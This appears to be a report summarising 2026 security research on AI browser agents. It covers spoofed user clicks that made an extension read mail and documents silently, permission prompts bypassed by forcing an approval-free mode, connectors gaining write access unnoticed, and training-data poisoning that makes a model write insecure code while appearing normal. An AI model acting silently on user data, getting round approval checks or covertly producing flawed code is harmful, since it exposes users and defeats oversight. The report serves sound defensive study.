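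*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's extension that Manifold Security found and published in July. The extension waited for the user to click before starting certain built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click came from a person. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. With the "Act without asking" mode on, this happened silently. Requiring the user's approval limits the damage only if other software can't fake that approval.

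*Open Sesame!* reports that in May, researchers at LayerX had already got around Anthropic's new permission prompts within three hours by forcing the extension into the same mode. A setting that removes every approval needs at least as much protection as the actions that would otherwise require approval.

Vedomosti summarises the other three cases, including the memory attack by Zhang and colleagues. In another, the firm PromptArmor found that connectors, which link an assistant to outside services, often gain new functions without the user's control. If a user connects a service when the connector can only read data, the agent may later be able to change that data too. Assistants could prevent this by keeping new functions switched off until the user approves them.

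The fourth case was data poisoning, in which fewer than ten malicious training examples were enough to make a model write insecure code while appearing to work normally. Limiting the agent's actions would do little to prevent this, because the user asked for the code and receives it in the usual way. Most of the July attacks exploited what the agent had access to, but countering this one requires checking the training data and the code.

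In tests a month later, Zenity found more than 20 security issues across the five companies' products. SC Media considered Google's Chrome with Gemini the only product that did well, but Gulf News reported that the researchers thought Atlas had the strongest protections. Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported. The other companies fixed some, and said they couldn't reproduce others, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring Atlas, but said it had strengthened the browser's protections and extended them to other browsing features.
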